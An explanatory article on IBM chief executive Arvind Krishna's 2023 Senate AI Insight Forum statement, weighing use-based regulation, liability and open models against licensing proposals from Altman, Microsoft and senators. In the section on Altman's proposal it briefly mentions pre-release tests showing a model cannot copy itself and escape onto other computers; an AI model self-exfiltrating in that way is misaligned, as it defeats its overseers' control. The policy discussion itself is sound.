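# IBM CEO Arvind Krishna's statement to the first Senate AI Insight Forum

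## The Senate forum and IBM's position before it

On 13 September 2023, Arvind Krishna, the chief executive of IBM, took part in the first AI Insight Forum, a closed meeting in the United States Senate. Senator Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, and three colleagues held nine of these forums that autumn. Congress had not passed a general law on AI, and Schumer wanted the forums to help Congress prepare one. In a statement that IBM published, Krishna asked senators to regulate the risky uses of AI, make the companies that build and deploy it liable for harm, and reject proposals to license AI models.

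### How the forum worked

Schumer, a New York Democrat, hosted the series with Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, counted 22 invited participants at the first session. They included the technology executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, and Elon Musk of Tesla and X. A list that the trade association CDIA compiled from news accounts also includes the AI researcher Deborah Raji, Janet Murguía of the civil rights group UnidosUS, and Clem Delangue of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Schumer said over 60 senators attended, while Miller put the number at more than 65, about two-thirds of the chamber.

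Accounts of the first forum's length vary between three hours and six, and six is the better figure. Miller writes that the second forum, on 24 October, lasted three hours, half the time allotted for the first. Schumer's *Floor Remarks On The Success Of The Second Bipartisan AI Insight Forum* also gives three hours for the second, and Axios' *Schumer previews the next AI forum* (2023) describes the first as a day's meeting. Six hours is the time the hosts set aside, though, so the session may have run shorter.

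The hosts shut out the press and the public, which some senators criticised, and did not let senators ask questions. The ban on questions was odd, because in July Axios' *Schumer, humbled by AI, crafts crash course for Senate* had explained that the forums would let senators ask basic questions without fear of looking ignorant. In *Opening Remarks For The Senate's Inaugural AI Insight Forum*, Schumer told his colleagues that their job was to "listen and learn", and that the committees would lead the way afterwards. He argued that committee hearings were not enough by themselves. He thought senators needed to understand the technology before they wrote bills about it, and he wanted them to learn from people who disagreed with one another in the same room. Eight more sessions followed. Fortune (2023) lists their subjects, which include innovation, the workforce, "doomsday scenarios" and national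 security. One session covered privacy, liability and open-source AI.

People outside the room can't verify most of what happened at the forum. Miller lists the available evidence as official statements, participants' remarks to the press, and leaks. Schumer's office published the participants' statements for the second forum together as *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, while Krishna's statement for the first reached the public through IBM. A prepared statement is good evidence of what a participant wanted senators to hear, but it doesn't show how anyone answered him or how much of it he had time to say aloud among 21 other speakers.

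Schumer told reporters, in *Remarks Outside Of The Inaugural Senate AI Insight Forum*, that he had asked everyone present whether the government was needed to regulate AI, and that every hand went up. The vote shows little, because participants could raise a hand whether they wanted a new federal agency with power to block a model or only wanted existing agencies to apply existing law. Miller reports roughly that split, with some participants calling for a new AI agency and others preferring to rely on bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops technical standards. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University professor who attended the second forum, told Miller that the vote had set a baseline, after which the question became what to regulate and how.

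### Use-based rules, licences and open weights

Suppose a company trains a language model and sells it to two customers. A bank uses it to help decide who gets a loan, and a restaurant guide uses it to suggest restaurants. Use-based regulation attaches duties to what each customer does with the model. The bank might have to test for bias and tell applicants that it uses AI, because lending is a high-risk use, meaning one that can seriously harm people. The restaurant guide would have to do little or nothing. The company that trained the model is the creator and the bank is a deployer, though one firm can be both.

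Under a licensing regime, the creator needs the government's permission before it builds or releases certain models, whatever customers later do with them. Altman had raised the idea with the Senate in May 2023. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), shows him suggesting "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above some threshold of capabilities. A country could license the most powerful models and still impose duties on banks.

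The third term, "open-weight model", refers to a model whose weights have been published, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. The weights are a very large set of numbers, produced by training, that determine how the model responds to any input. A company can instead keep the weights on its own computers and sell access to the model. Once a company publishes the weights, it cannot recall the copies that other people hold, so a licensing regime that covered such a model would have to require permission before publication.

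### Precision regulation, from 2019 to 2023

IBM had for years favoured use-based rules, which it called precision regulation. The name predates IBM's campaign on AI. In July 2019 Ryan Hagemann, an IBM policy executive, used it in a company blog post about Section 230, the 1996 US law that shields online services from most liability for what their users post. Nix (2019), in *IBM Joins Call to Trim Liability Shield for Google, Facebook*, reported the post the next day. Hagemann proposed that platforms should keep this protection only if they took reasonable care to curb illegal content, and that the duty should rest with the companies best able to act. According to BloombergQuint's *IBM Proposes Curbing Legal Protections for Internet Companies*, the change would have mostly affected social media platforms and required much less of a firm like IBM.

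Hagemann and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, then applied the term "precision regulation" to facial recognition in IBM's *“Precision Regulation” and Facial Recognition*. They distinguished software that only detects a face in a picture, software that checks a face against one stored profile (as a phone does when it unlocks), and software that searches for a face in a database. They argued that a smartphone and a police body camera should not face the same rules, so blanket bans were a mistake. They still wanted some uses to be off limits, including mass surveillance and racial profiling. They also wanted the Commerce Department to add facial recognition to its export control list, especially products that can search a database. Export controls apply before the buyer has used the product, although they depend on its destination and intended use.

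The version for AI in general came in January 2020, when IBM launched a policy group at the World Economic Forum in Davos. In IBM's *Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Hagemann and his colleague Jean-Marc Leclerc divided companies into "providers", which supply AI, and "owners", which put it to commercial use, a forerunner of the later talk of creators and deployers. They gave both groups five duties:

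- appoint an official responsible for AI ethics;
- assess each system's potential for harm, and go deeper where the risk is higher;
- disclose what the system is for;
- be able to explain decisions that matter to individuals;
- test for bias, before and after release.

The weight of a duty would depend on the system's intended use, how far it ran without human involvement, and how much the user relied on it.

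Some of these proposals could only loosely be called regulation. Hagemann and Leclerc thought that good testing could rest on agreed definitions, best practices and global standards, without "new and potentially cumbersome AI-specific regulatory requirements". They suggested partial protection from liability for companies that certified to such standards. In its press release, preserved in MC Press Online's *Davos Panel Hosted By IBM CEO Ginni Rometty Explores Precision Regulation*, IBM also proposed government spot checks for higher-risk uses. It reported a poll it had sponsored, in which 62% of Americans preferred a precision regulation approach to technology and fewer than 10% supported broad regulation. The poll is weak evidence of public support because one of the options was IBM's own slogan.

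*The next frontier in tech policy* (Brody and Carville, 2020) described the aim of the proposals as rules stricter than industry alone might write and looser than governments might impose. Christopher Padilla, IBM's head of government affairs, told Brody and Carville that if companies just said no, or waited, governments would eventually react to some event with more prescriptive rules. Other technology companies also asked for rules that week. CIO Dive noted that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had called for AI regulation two days earlier, and that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in Davos that the world should not wait for the technology to mature.

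Montgomery made the argument to Congress on 16 May 2023, at the same hearing where Altman proposed licences. In *Testimony of Christina Montgomery*, Montgomery (2023) compared AI to a wrench, which can be used to assemble a desk or an airplane. The rules for those products depend on what they are for and hardly at all on the wrench. She therefore urged Congress to govern "the deployment of AI in specific use-cases" rather than the technology itself. She asked for stricter rules where the risk is greater, clear guidance on which uses count as high-risk, and for consumers to know when they are dealing with an AI system. She also wanted companies with high-risk uses to be required to assess their systems' impact, test them for bias, and attest that they had done so. She said that regulating AI "in a vacuum, rather than its application" would be "a serious error", and she saw no need for the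 six-month pause in AI development that an open letter had demanded in March.

IBM's position did not separate the tool from its use as cleanly as the wrench comparison does. Montgomery also wanted the law to make developers disclose technical information about how they built a model, how it performs and what data they trained it on. Developers would have that duty however the model was used, so IBM was asking Congress for some regulation of models themselves.

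At the hearing, Senator Richard Durbin said he could not recall large companies coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them", and he asked Montgomery what had changed. She answered that this was "not a new position" for IBM and that AI should be regulated "at the point of risk", where technology meets society. The documents since 2019 support her on the timing, but IBM's position on testing had hardened. In 2020 IBM relied on standards and incentives, but by 2023 Montgomery wanted Congress to require impact assessments.

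Three weeks later, Montgomery (2023) gave details on enforcement in written answers to senators, *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery*. IBM wanted a federal law to override state laws on the same concerns. It wanted expert agencies to enforce the rules, with no private right of action, so individuals could not sue under them. It saw no need for a new liability framework because existing common law would resolve most such questions. But it did not want the Section 230 shield extended to AI. Overriding state laws and ruling out private suits under the federal law would spare companies differing state rules and many lawsuits, while denying them the Section 230 shield would leave AI companies, including IBM, more exposed in court.

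Krishna made the case himself in July, when Schumer came to IBM's Manhattan offices to present his plan for the forums, which would begin in September. FedScoop's *Schumer: Congress has ‘no choice’ but to join the AI revolution* quotes Krishna as saying that "one must not try to regulate the actual algorithms" and reports his view that Congress must regulate use cases, because they are the source of both benefit and harm. FedScoop also reported that IBM opposed a new federal agency for AI. Krishna called himself an "extreme believer" in Schumer's approach, and he told Axios that AI companies should stop touting "responsible" AI and start backing specific legislative texts.

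### What IBM sells, and what it had already promised

IBM sells AI mainly to businesses and governments. Montgomery told the senators that IBM "is not a consumer-facing company", and that its clients use AI to run supply chains, modernise electricity grids and protect financial networks from fraud. In her written answers, she favoured rules aimed at the entities "actually deploying AI systems that interact with individuals". Such rules would often reach IBM's customers, or consumer technology companies, before they reached IBM, whereas a licensing regime for creators could reach IBM directly. The position therefore suits IBM, but it could also hurt its business, because the uses Montgomery singled out as risky include credit, employment and law enforcement, which are business and government uses. Customers with heavy regulatory duties may buy less AI or demand more from their suppliers.

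IBM also has a stake in openness because it owns Red Hat, an open-source software provider it acquired in July 2019. When President Biden issued an executive order on AI in the autumn of 2023, Krishna said the best way to address safety concerns was "through open innovation", his term for AI development in which many companies, researchers and open-source developers can take part. He also expected it to help competition, according to ChannelDrive's *IBM CEO Welcomes US Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*. IBM's vice chairman, Gary Cohn, praised a Senate bill that year for ensuring "a level playing field for both open source and proprietary AI", in a collection of endorsements from the Office of Senator Thune. In the Tyler Morning Telegraph's *IBM exec explains the difference between it and prominent AI competitors*, Montgomery objected to letting "a handful of the largest technology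 companies" define the regulatory landscape. Brody and Carville wrote in 2020 that IBM, once a world leader, had lagged behind the technology sector for years. A company in that position has an obvious reason to want good models to be widely available, and to worry about rules that only the leaders might easily meet.

On 12 September, the day before the forum, IBM and seven other companies signed voluntary commitments on AI safety with the Biden administration, as another seven had done in July. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) gives the terms. The companies promised to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, for biosecurity, cybersecurity and other risks, to develop ways of marking AI-generated content, and to report publicly on what their systems can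 and cannot do. They also agreed to release model weights "only when intended and when security risks are considered", which does not rule out open-weight models.

Testing before release is a duty on the creator that applies before anyone deploys the system, so its timing is closer to that of a licence than to that of precision regulation. Unlike a licence, the commitments were not legally binding, and no official could use them to stop a release. When Krishna arrived at the forum, IBM had pledged to test its models before releasing them but opposed requiring government permission to release them.

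## Krishna's case: regulate uses, impose liability, reject licences

The press quoted little of Krishna's forum statement. A CNET column from that week, which the website ciplawyer.cn reprinted as *AI and You* (2023), quotes four short sentences of it. Krishna told senators to "regulate AI risk, not AI algorithms", because "not all uses of AI carry the same level of risk". He wanted rules for "end uses", meaning "when, where, and how AI products are used", and thought this would promote both innovation and accountability.

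Krishna made his case more fully in an article that newspapers and websites carried under his name. One version, Inquirer Business' *How governments and companies should advance trusted AI* (2023), was printed in the Philippines on 10 October. Three of the four sentences from the forum statement reappear in it word for word, so Krishna probably based the article on the statement. His arguments about computer chips, liability and licences come from the article and from interviews, and senators may not have received them in the same words. The article's wording also varied with the audience. In the version on the South African site IT-Online, Krishna addresses Congress and the administration, warns about Section 230 and endorses a National AI Research Resource. In the Philippine version, he addresses "policy leaders" and mentions neither Section 230 nor the research resource.

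### Rules for uses

Krishna's first recommendation was precision regulation, which IBM had promoted since 2020. Under this approach, the rules depend on the context in which a company deploys AI. His examples of serious harm were the spread of misinformation, biased lending decisions and damage to election integrity.

He later gave two more reasons for not regulating the technology itself. In *Why IBM's CEO says don't regulate AI technology*, Jacobino quotes him asking people to imagine regulating the internet in 1995 by regulating dial-up modems. He added that if a country regulates a digital technology, the work "will go offshore". The modem example is a good argument against writing technical details into a statute, since they date quickly, but it doesn't rule out a law that lets an agency update them. The offshore argument is weaker, because a government can apply its rules to any model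 sold in its market, wherever the developer trained it.

Krishna's examples of high-risk uses are also less alike than he suggests. A lender is a known company, and its regulator can enforce a rule about lending. Someone who floods an election with invented news may be anonymous or in another country. In October 2023, before a British summit on AI safety, Krishna called fears about AI and national security "well founded", according to Armitage (2023) in the *Sunday Times*. He said the misuse of AI for terrorism, bioterrorism and cyberattacks was "a good topic to worry about". These uses are already crimes, and a rule for deployers would add little to deter people willing to commit them. To do more about such people, the law would probably have to regulate the model or access to it, which Krishna's article does not propose.

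### The comparison with computer chips

Krishna cites semiconductors as a precedent to show that use-based rules work. He writes that "we have never licensed the invention of new chips" and that instead "we regulate when, where, and how those products are used". The first claim is right in that an American company needs no federal permission to design a faster processor.

The second half is only partly right, as US export controls show. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began to require a licence for selling the most powerful AI chips to China. It identified these chips by what they could do. A chip fell under the rule if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and also scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing performance:

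performance = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers processed

Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI models, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 312 by 16 gives 4,992, and the chip exchanges data at 600 gigabytes per second, so it met both conditions. A supplier therefore needed a licence to sell A100s to a Chinese hospital for reading medical scans, just as it did to sell them to a Chinese weapons laboratory.

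The "where" in Krishna's description fits well because the rule depended on the destination, but the "how" fits less well. Some of the 2022 controls did concern use, since exporters also needed a licence for certain weaker chips if they knew the buyer would put them in a Chinese supercomputer. For the strongest chips, though, the technical threshold determined whether exporters needed a licence, and the government could refuse a sale before anyone had used the product.

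Later events partly support Krishna on a different point: technical thresholds invite evasion, and regulators have to keep revising them. Nvidia brought out the A800, a version of the A100 that escaped the rule by exchanging data at only 400 gigabytes per second. On 17 October 2023, a week after Krishna's article appeared in the Philippines, the Commerce Department announced that it would drop the data-exchange condition, which brought the A800 under the rule. But the government responded by improving the threshold rather than abandoning thresholds altogether.

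The comparison has another problem with open-weight models. A chipmaker can refuse to sell to some customers, but a developer that publishes a model's weights makes them available in every country at once. A control on exporting the weights would therefore amount to a control on publishing them, which is close to the licensing regime Krishna opposes. The chip precedent supports his case against licences to do research or build a model much more than his case against licences to release one.

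### Liability and Section 230

Krishna's second recommendation is to "make AI creators and deployers accountable, not immune to liability". He writes that a company that uses AI to make employment decisions "cannot claim immunity from employment discrimination charges", and that a developer whose financial algorithm promotes fraud should be liable for the harm. He adds that legislation should take account of the different roles of creators and deployers.

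Krishna calls Section 230 a "cautionary tale". Under that law, if a user posts a lie about a neighbour on a social network, the neighbour can sue the user but generally not the network, even if the network carelessly left the post up. Krishna objects to a broad shield that applies "irrespective of reasonable care", as Hagemann did in 2019, and was warning Congress against creating a new one. It is doubtful whether Section 230 itself covers AI, because a chatbot generates its own answers rather than just passing on what another person wrote.

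*How to close AI's accountability loophole*, a *Financial Times* column in FT Chinese, draws the same lesson from social media and takes it further. It argues that social media companies exploited a legal loophole to gain market dominance. It also points out that chatbots giving medical advice face neither the malpractice liability nor the licensing oversight that human doctors face. Of these two controls, Krishna wants only liability for AI developers.

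He explained his reasons in an October 2023 interview, reported in Politico's *IBM CEO*. He argued that "two thousand years of economic history" show that people behave more accountably when they are legally liable for what they create. In his view, AI companies would build safer systems and respect laws such as copyright if they could be taken to court for breaking the law. The mechanism is plausible, and others have since made the same case. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes liability as a direct financial incentive to look for risks and build protections before release. However, the incentive weakens when victims can't trace the harm to a particular system, or when the damage would be far larger than the company could pay.

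Krishna told Politico that his position "doesn't probably make me very popular amongst everybody", and he acknowledged that IBM would face legal risk under the rules he supported. He thought the risk was limited, partly because IBM mostly builds models for other companies, which have a financial interest in obeying the law. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Meta's Llama 2 were open to a much wider range of users. The admission counts in his favour, but if he was right about the exposure, the liability he was asking for would fall more heavily on IBM's competitors. His explanation is also awkward for the rest of his case, because Llama 2 is an open-weight model, and he elsewhere praises as open innovation the same wide access that he treated here as a source of legal risk.

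Politico notes that Krishna did not elaborate on how lawmakers should enforce accountability, and he said that "we can debate how do you make people accountable". IBM had given senators a narrower answer on liability in June, when Montgomery rejected Altman's call for a new liability framework. She allowed that AI might in "discrete situations" produce a new kind of harm that would require lawmakers to reconsider who is liable. Her answer suggests that Krishna was mostly asking Congress not to grant immunity and to let existing law work.

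Krishna's liability proposal has some value because existing law does apply to AI companies. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* (2025), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, rejects the idea that these companies are free of liability until legislators act. But the proposal is more modest than "hold tech firms accountable" suggests. Krishna sounded more ambitious in the interview that Jacobino reported, where he wanted developers to be accountable "for what the models can do". Taken literally, that would make developers answer for a model's abilities however customers used it, which would be hard to reconcile with regulating only uses.

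### A biased loan model

Suppose a bank buys a credit model from a developer and uses it to decide on loans. Among applicants who would have repaid, the model rejects 10% of white applicants and 25% of Black applicants, though nobody at either company intended the disparity.

As the deployer, the bank can't excuse itself by blaming the model. Krishna's employment example implies this, and US law already worked this way. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. In 2023 the regulation under that Act also covered policies that looked neutral but harmed one group more, unless the lender had a legitimate business need that it could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way. The bank would have to defend its refusals on those terms and give each applicant specific reasons. Six days after the forum, the Consumer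 Financial Protection Bureau reminded lenders that they still had to give these reasons when they used AI. Krishna has since cited banking as a model for AI policy. In Fox Business' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna warns Washington must find 'Goldilocks' middle ground*, he says banking regulators did not treat AI as "a different technology" and were always going to regulate the use.

The developer's position is less clear. Krishna told Politico that developers should answer for flaws in their systems that cause real-world harm. Suppose the developer trained the model on biased old loan decisions and falsely told the bank it had tested for bias. The flaw is then plainly the developer's, and the bank could try to recover its losses under the contract. But software contracts often disclaim liability. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that American courts threw out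 such disclaimers for physical products in the twentieth century, while those for software still hold. A large bank could at least negotiate for better terms.

The rejected applicants have no contract with the developer, so they would probably have to persuade a court that the developer owed them a duty of care. Courts are often reluctant to find such a duty when the only loss is financial, so in practice the bank might pay for the developer's mistake. Companies can shift such costs by agreement. In September 2023 IBM promised legal cover to business customers accused of unintentionally infringing copyright or other intellectual property through its generative AI, but that promise would not help a bank accused of discrimination.

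The case gets harder if the bank retrained the model on its own records or chose the score below which it refuses a loan, because it would then have both helped create the system and deployed it. This arrangement is common for IBM. Montgomery told TheStreet, in an interview reprinted by the Tyler Morning Telegraph, that the company's aim was "enabling our clients to be AI creators". Krishna wants the law to treat the two roles separately but gives no rule for dividing blame when one company fills both.

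Krishna also doesn't say who would decide whether a use is high-risk. Lending clearly qualifies, because he names it. But a model that only ranks applications for human staff could do the same damage if the staff rarely look at the lowest-ranked ones, and someone would have to decide whether that use is high-risk too.

His article also does not say who would enforce the rules. IBM wanted to leave enforcement to existing agencies, with no right for individuals to sue. That fits poorly with his argument that the prospect of being taken to court makes companies careful. Under the 1974 Act, the applicants can sue the bank. But if a new AI law also required the bank to test its model for bias, and the bank skipped the test, IBM's plan would not let the applicants sue over that failure. They would have to rely on an agency to act.

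Then there is "reasonable care", the standard Krishna mentions when he criticises Section 230. In the law of negligence, it means the care that a sensible person would take in the circumstances. A well-known formula from the American judge Learned Hand, in a 1947 case about a runaway barge, treats a company as careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it should have expected:

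B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose a bias test costs the developer $50,000, and without it there is a 10% chance of a flaw that costs applicants $2 million. The expected loss is $200,000, more than the test costs, so skipping the test is careless. But P may be unknown before release, and experts disagree about which test to run. One test compares refusal rates among all applicants, and another compares them only among people who would have repaid. A model can pass one and fail the other. Without a standard from Congress or an agency, courts would have to settle these questions case by case, after people had been refused loans. Care might not be a defence for the bank, since it can test diligently and still break the discrimination rules.

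### Licences and open innovation

Krishna's third recommendation is to "support open AI innovation, not an AI licensing regime". He writes that licensing would be "a serious blow to open innovation" and could create "a form of regulatory capture", in which the regulated firms bend the rules to their own advantage. He expects it to increase costs, hinder innovation, disadvantage smaller companies and open-source developers, and "cement the market power of a few players". He offers no figures or historical cases for these claims.

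The argument about cost is fairly good. Much of the expense of a licence, such as lawyers, documentation and required tests, is no lower for a small applicant. If an application costs $1 million, a company spending $1 billion on a model will hardly notice, while a laboratory with a budget of $2 million will probably give up. Open-source projects have an additional difficulty, because dozens of people may modify a model and publish their own versions, and it isn't obvious which of them would apply or whether every new version would need its own licence.

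According to the capture argument, an agency that has to judge whether an advanced model is safe will need advice, and the companies that build such models know the most about them. Those companies could recommend standards that match what they already do.

Both arguments depend on how Congress designs the licence. Altman had suggested licensing only above a threshold of capabilities, which would exempt most small developers. Krishna's article doesn't discuss thresholds. Small companies could still suffer indirectly, because many of them build on large open-weight models that a company such as Meta might then need permission to release. Krishna warns only about firms capturing a regulator to keep competitors out, but firms can also capture one to weaken its rules. Caitlin Seeley George of the digital rights group Fight for the Future complained that half the people at the forum represented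 industries that would "profit off lax AI regulations".

Krishna's objection to the cost of licences also applies to liability. Lyons (2025), in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, argues that special liability rules for AI, such as those in Colorado and New York City, deter adoption and favour well-resourced organisations over start-ups and nonprofits. Krishna says nearly the same about licences. He doesn't propose to exempt open-source developers from liability, and someone who gives a model away has no sales revenue to pay for insurance or a lawyer. The two burdens do differ, because every applicant has to pay for a licence before release, while liability costs most for those whose systems do harm.

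The positive half of the recommendation is that AI should be "built by and for the many, not the few". Krishna claims that an open ecosystem is good for competition, innovation, skills and security, and that it lets a more diverse group of people shape the models. The competition claim is the most straightforward, since a company that can download a good model doesn't have to buy one from a rival. The security claim is the most disputable, because outsiders can inspect an open-weight model and report its flaws, but they can also remove its safeguards. Krishna doesn't weigh one against the other. The term "open innovation" is also loose. Cox (2025), testifying for IBM to the House of Representatives, used it alongside partnerships with universities and other companies, which a firm can have without publishing any weights.

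Krishna's one concrete request for public support was funding for the National AI Research Resource, a proposed shared pool of computing power and data for researchers who can't afford their own. In January 2023 a federal task force estimated that it would cost $2.6 billion over six years. Three of the forum's four hosts, Heinrich, Young and Rounds, had already sponsored a bill in July to establish it. The resource would help with the cost of training large models, which is more than most universities can pay, with or without licences. Its proposed budget of a little over $400 million a year for the whole country could support a great deal of academic research, but would not enable many universities to compete with the largest companies.

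## The case for licences and the reception of Krishna's view

In 2023, supporters of licences agreed with Krishna about most AI. Microsoft thought existing law already covered a bank that used AI to decide on mortgages, and Altman told senators he didn't want to slow down start-ups, independent researchers or open-source projects. They disagreed with him about the few most capable models, which they thought a regulator should examine before release.

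### What Altman proposed

Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the May hearing records the details of Altman's proposal. When Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what rules they would make if they were in charge for a day, Altman named three. A new agency would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. The government would set safety standards, including tests a model had to pass before release, such as showing that it could not copy itself and escape onto other computers. Independent experts would then audit the model against those standards.

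Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the threshold for a licence should be. Altman said the easiest measure would be the amount of computing used to train a model, though regulators would have to keep adjusting the threshold. Suppose Congress required a licence for any training run of more than 10²⁶ calculations. If researchers then found a way to get the same results with half as many, a developer could build an equally capable model with 5 × 10²⁵ calculations and need no licence. Altman preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, and suggested covering models that can manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. That is closer to the danger, but a developer may not know what a model can do until after training it. A licence to train would therefore have to be based on computing or on a forecast of the model's abilities.

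Altman did not think the models of 2023 needed licences. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that he had in mind artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, which he said might be a long way off. His written evidence, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), was also milder than his answers. It suggested "licensing or registration requirements", and a developer that only has to register doesn't need to wait for permission.

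Hirono made one of the better objections to IBM's approach. She pointed out to Montgomery that the same AI tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, and doubted that rules about uses could separate the two. Legislators can ban the fraud, and mostly already have, but a general-purpose model has no single intended use that a regulator could classify as high-risk or low-risk in advance.

### What a licence would have required

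Nine days after the hearing, Microsoft endorsed Altman's call in a policy paper, *Governing AI*, and described the licence in more detail. A developer of a "highly capable" model would have to:

1. notify the regulator before a large training run;
2. assess the model for dangerous or unexpected capabilities, with several checkpoints along the way;
3. have its own staff and outside experts test the model extensively before release;
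4. control how it released the model, according to the remaining risk;
5. monitor the model after release, to check that the safeguards worked and that people stayed in control.

The data centres that ran these models would need licences too. Their operators would have to meet cybersecurity and physical security standards and, for sensitive uses, know who their customers were. Microsoft suggested that operators might also report any customer whose computing looked like a large training run.

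Microsoft's main reason for acting before release was that nobody fully knew what these models could do. It said that even after rigorous testing, developers had sometimes discovered the limits of a model's abilities only by letting people use it. Rules for known uses can't cover an ability that nobody has found yet. The paper also warned that moving a model's weights from one country to another was "currently trivial", so if a regulator waited for harm, the model might already be out of its reach.

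This is a good argument against relying only on rules about how AI is used, but it also counts against licences. If the developer's own tests miss dangerous abilities before release, a regulator's tests will probably miss some of them too. The evidence supports the last two requirements on Microsoft's list, gradual release and monitoring, more strongly than it supports a single decision to approve or refuse.

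Krishna was right to worry about how such a regime would affect open-weight models. A company that publishes weights can't make everyone who downloads them use a licensed data centre, or monitor what those people do. Microsoft wrote that many experts thought keeping weights secret would be essential for security. Smith (2023), in *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, told senators that the effect on open-source models was one of the "critical consequences" they still had to consider. Most open models would have fallen below the threshold, but developers could hardly have released the weights of a model above it.

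Microsoft also had a commercial interest in its proposal. It had built the supercomputer on which OpenAI developed its models, and it rented out data centres of the kind that would need a licence. A small cloud company might have struggled to qualify. Microsoft did say developers and infrastructure operators could build their own facilities and apply for licences.

Smith compared the licence to aircraft certification, telling senators that Boeing can't sell a new plane to an airline until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified it as safe, according to the Seattle radio station KUOW. The comparison helps his case because nobody thinks airlines should test a new plane by carrying passengers. But aviation regulators can draw on decades of crash investigations and agreed engineering tests, and AI had nothing comparable in 2023. Boeing is also an awkward example to use when trying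 to calm fears of regulatory capture. The FAA had left much of the certification work on the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

Licensing had support from both parties in the Senate. The week before the forum, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, published an outline for an AI law. They led the subcommittee that had heard Altman and Montgomery in May. Inside Privacy (2023) quotes Blumenthal calling it the first "tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint" for enforceable AI protections. He hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year.

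The outline would have required licences from more companies than Altman's plan. DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or “high risk” AI models* (2023) quotes it as covering both "sophisticated general purpose AI models (e.g. GPT-4)" and models "used in high-risk situations (e.g. facial recognition)". The second group is defined by use, as Krishna wanted, but the senators would have required a licence for it. A small company selling facial recognition might have needed one even if its model was far less capable than GPT-4. Krishna's warning about the burden on small firms therefore applies better to this outline than to Altman's plan.

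An independent oversight body would have issued the licences and audited the companies that applied. According to the law firm Crowell, Blumenthal and Hawley also wanted to make clear that Section 230 does not protect AI, and to let people sue AI companies that violated their privacy or civil rights or caused other harm. Krishna had presented liability as something Congress should choose instead of licensing, but the senators wanted both. IBM also did not want a new AI law to let individuals sue.

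Hawley had begun closer to Krishna's position. In May he told the witnesses that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and asked why Congress shouldn't just let people sue AI companies. The September outline would still have created an agency, but it would have let people go to court if the agency failed them. This is a reasonable answer to the danger of capture, but it does nothing about the cost of licences for small companies.

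Smith, Microsoft's president, backed the outline at a Senate hearing on 12 September, the day before Krishna asked senators at the forum to reject licensing. Quartz (2023) reported that Smith called licensing "indispensable" in high-risk scenarios but admitted that it would not solve every problem.

### Altman against Krishna

Few people publicly responded to Krishna's statement by name, so the main evidence of its reception is the wider debate about licences and open models, in which he was one of many participants.

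In a short news briefing, *Top U.S. tech leaders at Senate meeting agree AI regulation is needed*, Hemmadi (2023) reported in one line that Altman wanted a licensing regime and Krishna said it would stifle innovation. Hemmadi also listed other disagreements among the guests, such as whether AI threatened human existence, but did not examine Altman's or Krishna's reasons.

The contrast was accurate, but IBM had been less firm four months earlier. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked Montgomery in May whether companies should need a licence to produce AI tools, she answered "some of them potentially, yes", then returned to the need to define which risks mattered. This hurried answer to a hostile question is weak evidence that IBM ever favoured licences, but it suggests that IBM's witness could imagine cases where a licence made sense. Krishna's later argument allows for no such cases.

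Graham also pressed Montgomery on whether AI needed its own agency. Altman and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified with them, thought it did. Montgomery said she didn't think so, because regulators already had authority in their own fields and Congress should not delay action on present risks. Senator Christopher Coons replied that those regulators lacked money and legal powers. Later, Senator Cory Booker asked if she could imagine a need for a nimble agency to monitor AI. She said "absolutely", but her explanation was mainly about giving the government enough skill and resources to regulate uses of AI.

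The guests at the September forum also split over whether to create a new agency, a question partly separate from licensing. Congress could create an agency that only studies AI and advises other regulators, or it could give a licensing power to an existing department. IBM's preference for existing regulators works well for loans, since banking regulators already understand lending. It works less well for a general-purpose model that might help someone make a biological weapon, because no existing regulator had clear responsibility for checking such a model before release. A new agency would not necessarily do better, though. Blumenthal, who supported one, warned that companies would "run circles around" it if it lacked money and scientific expertise.

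### Zuckerberg and the safety of open models

Krishna's most important ally on open models was Meta, which had released Llama 2 in July. Zuckerberg (2023), in *Mark Zuckerberg’s Remarks at AI Forum*, told senators that the two defining issues for AI were safety and access. He gave four reasons for favouring openness:

- American companies should set the standard the world uses, and the next leading open model came from Abu Dhabi.
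- Developers can build safeguards into open models through the choice of training data, testing and further training.
- Open-source software is generally safer because more people can find and fix its faults.
- Open models give more people and businesses access to the technology.

The last two reasons support Krishna's case for open innovation almost point for point. But the security argument is weaker for models than for ordinary software, because nobody can read billions of weights and correct a fault the way a programmer can with a line of code.

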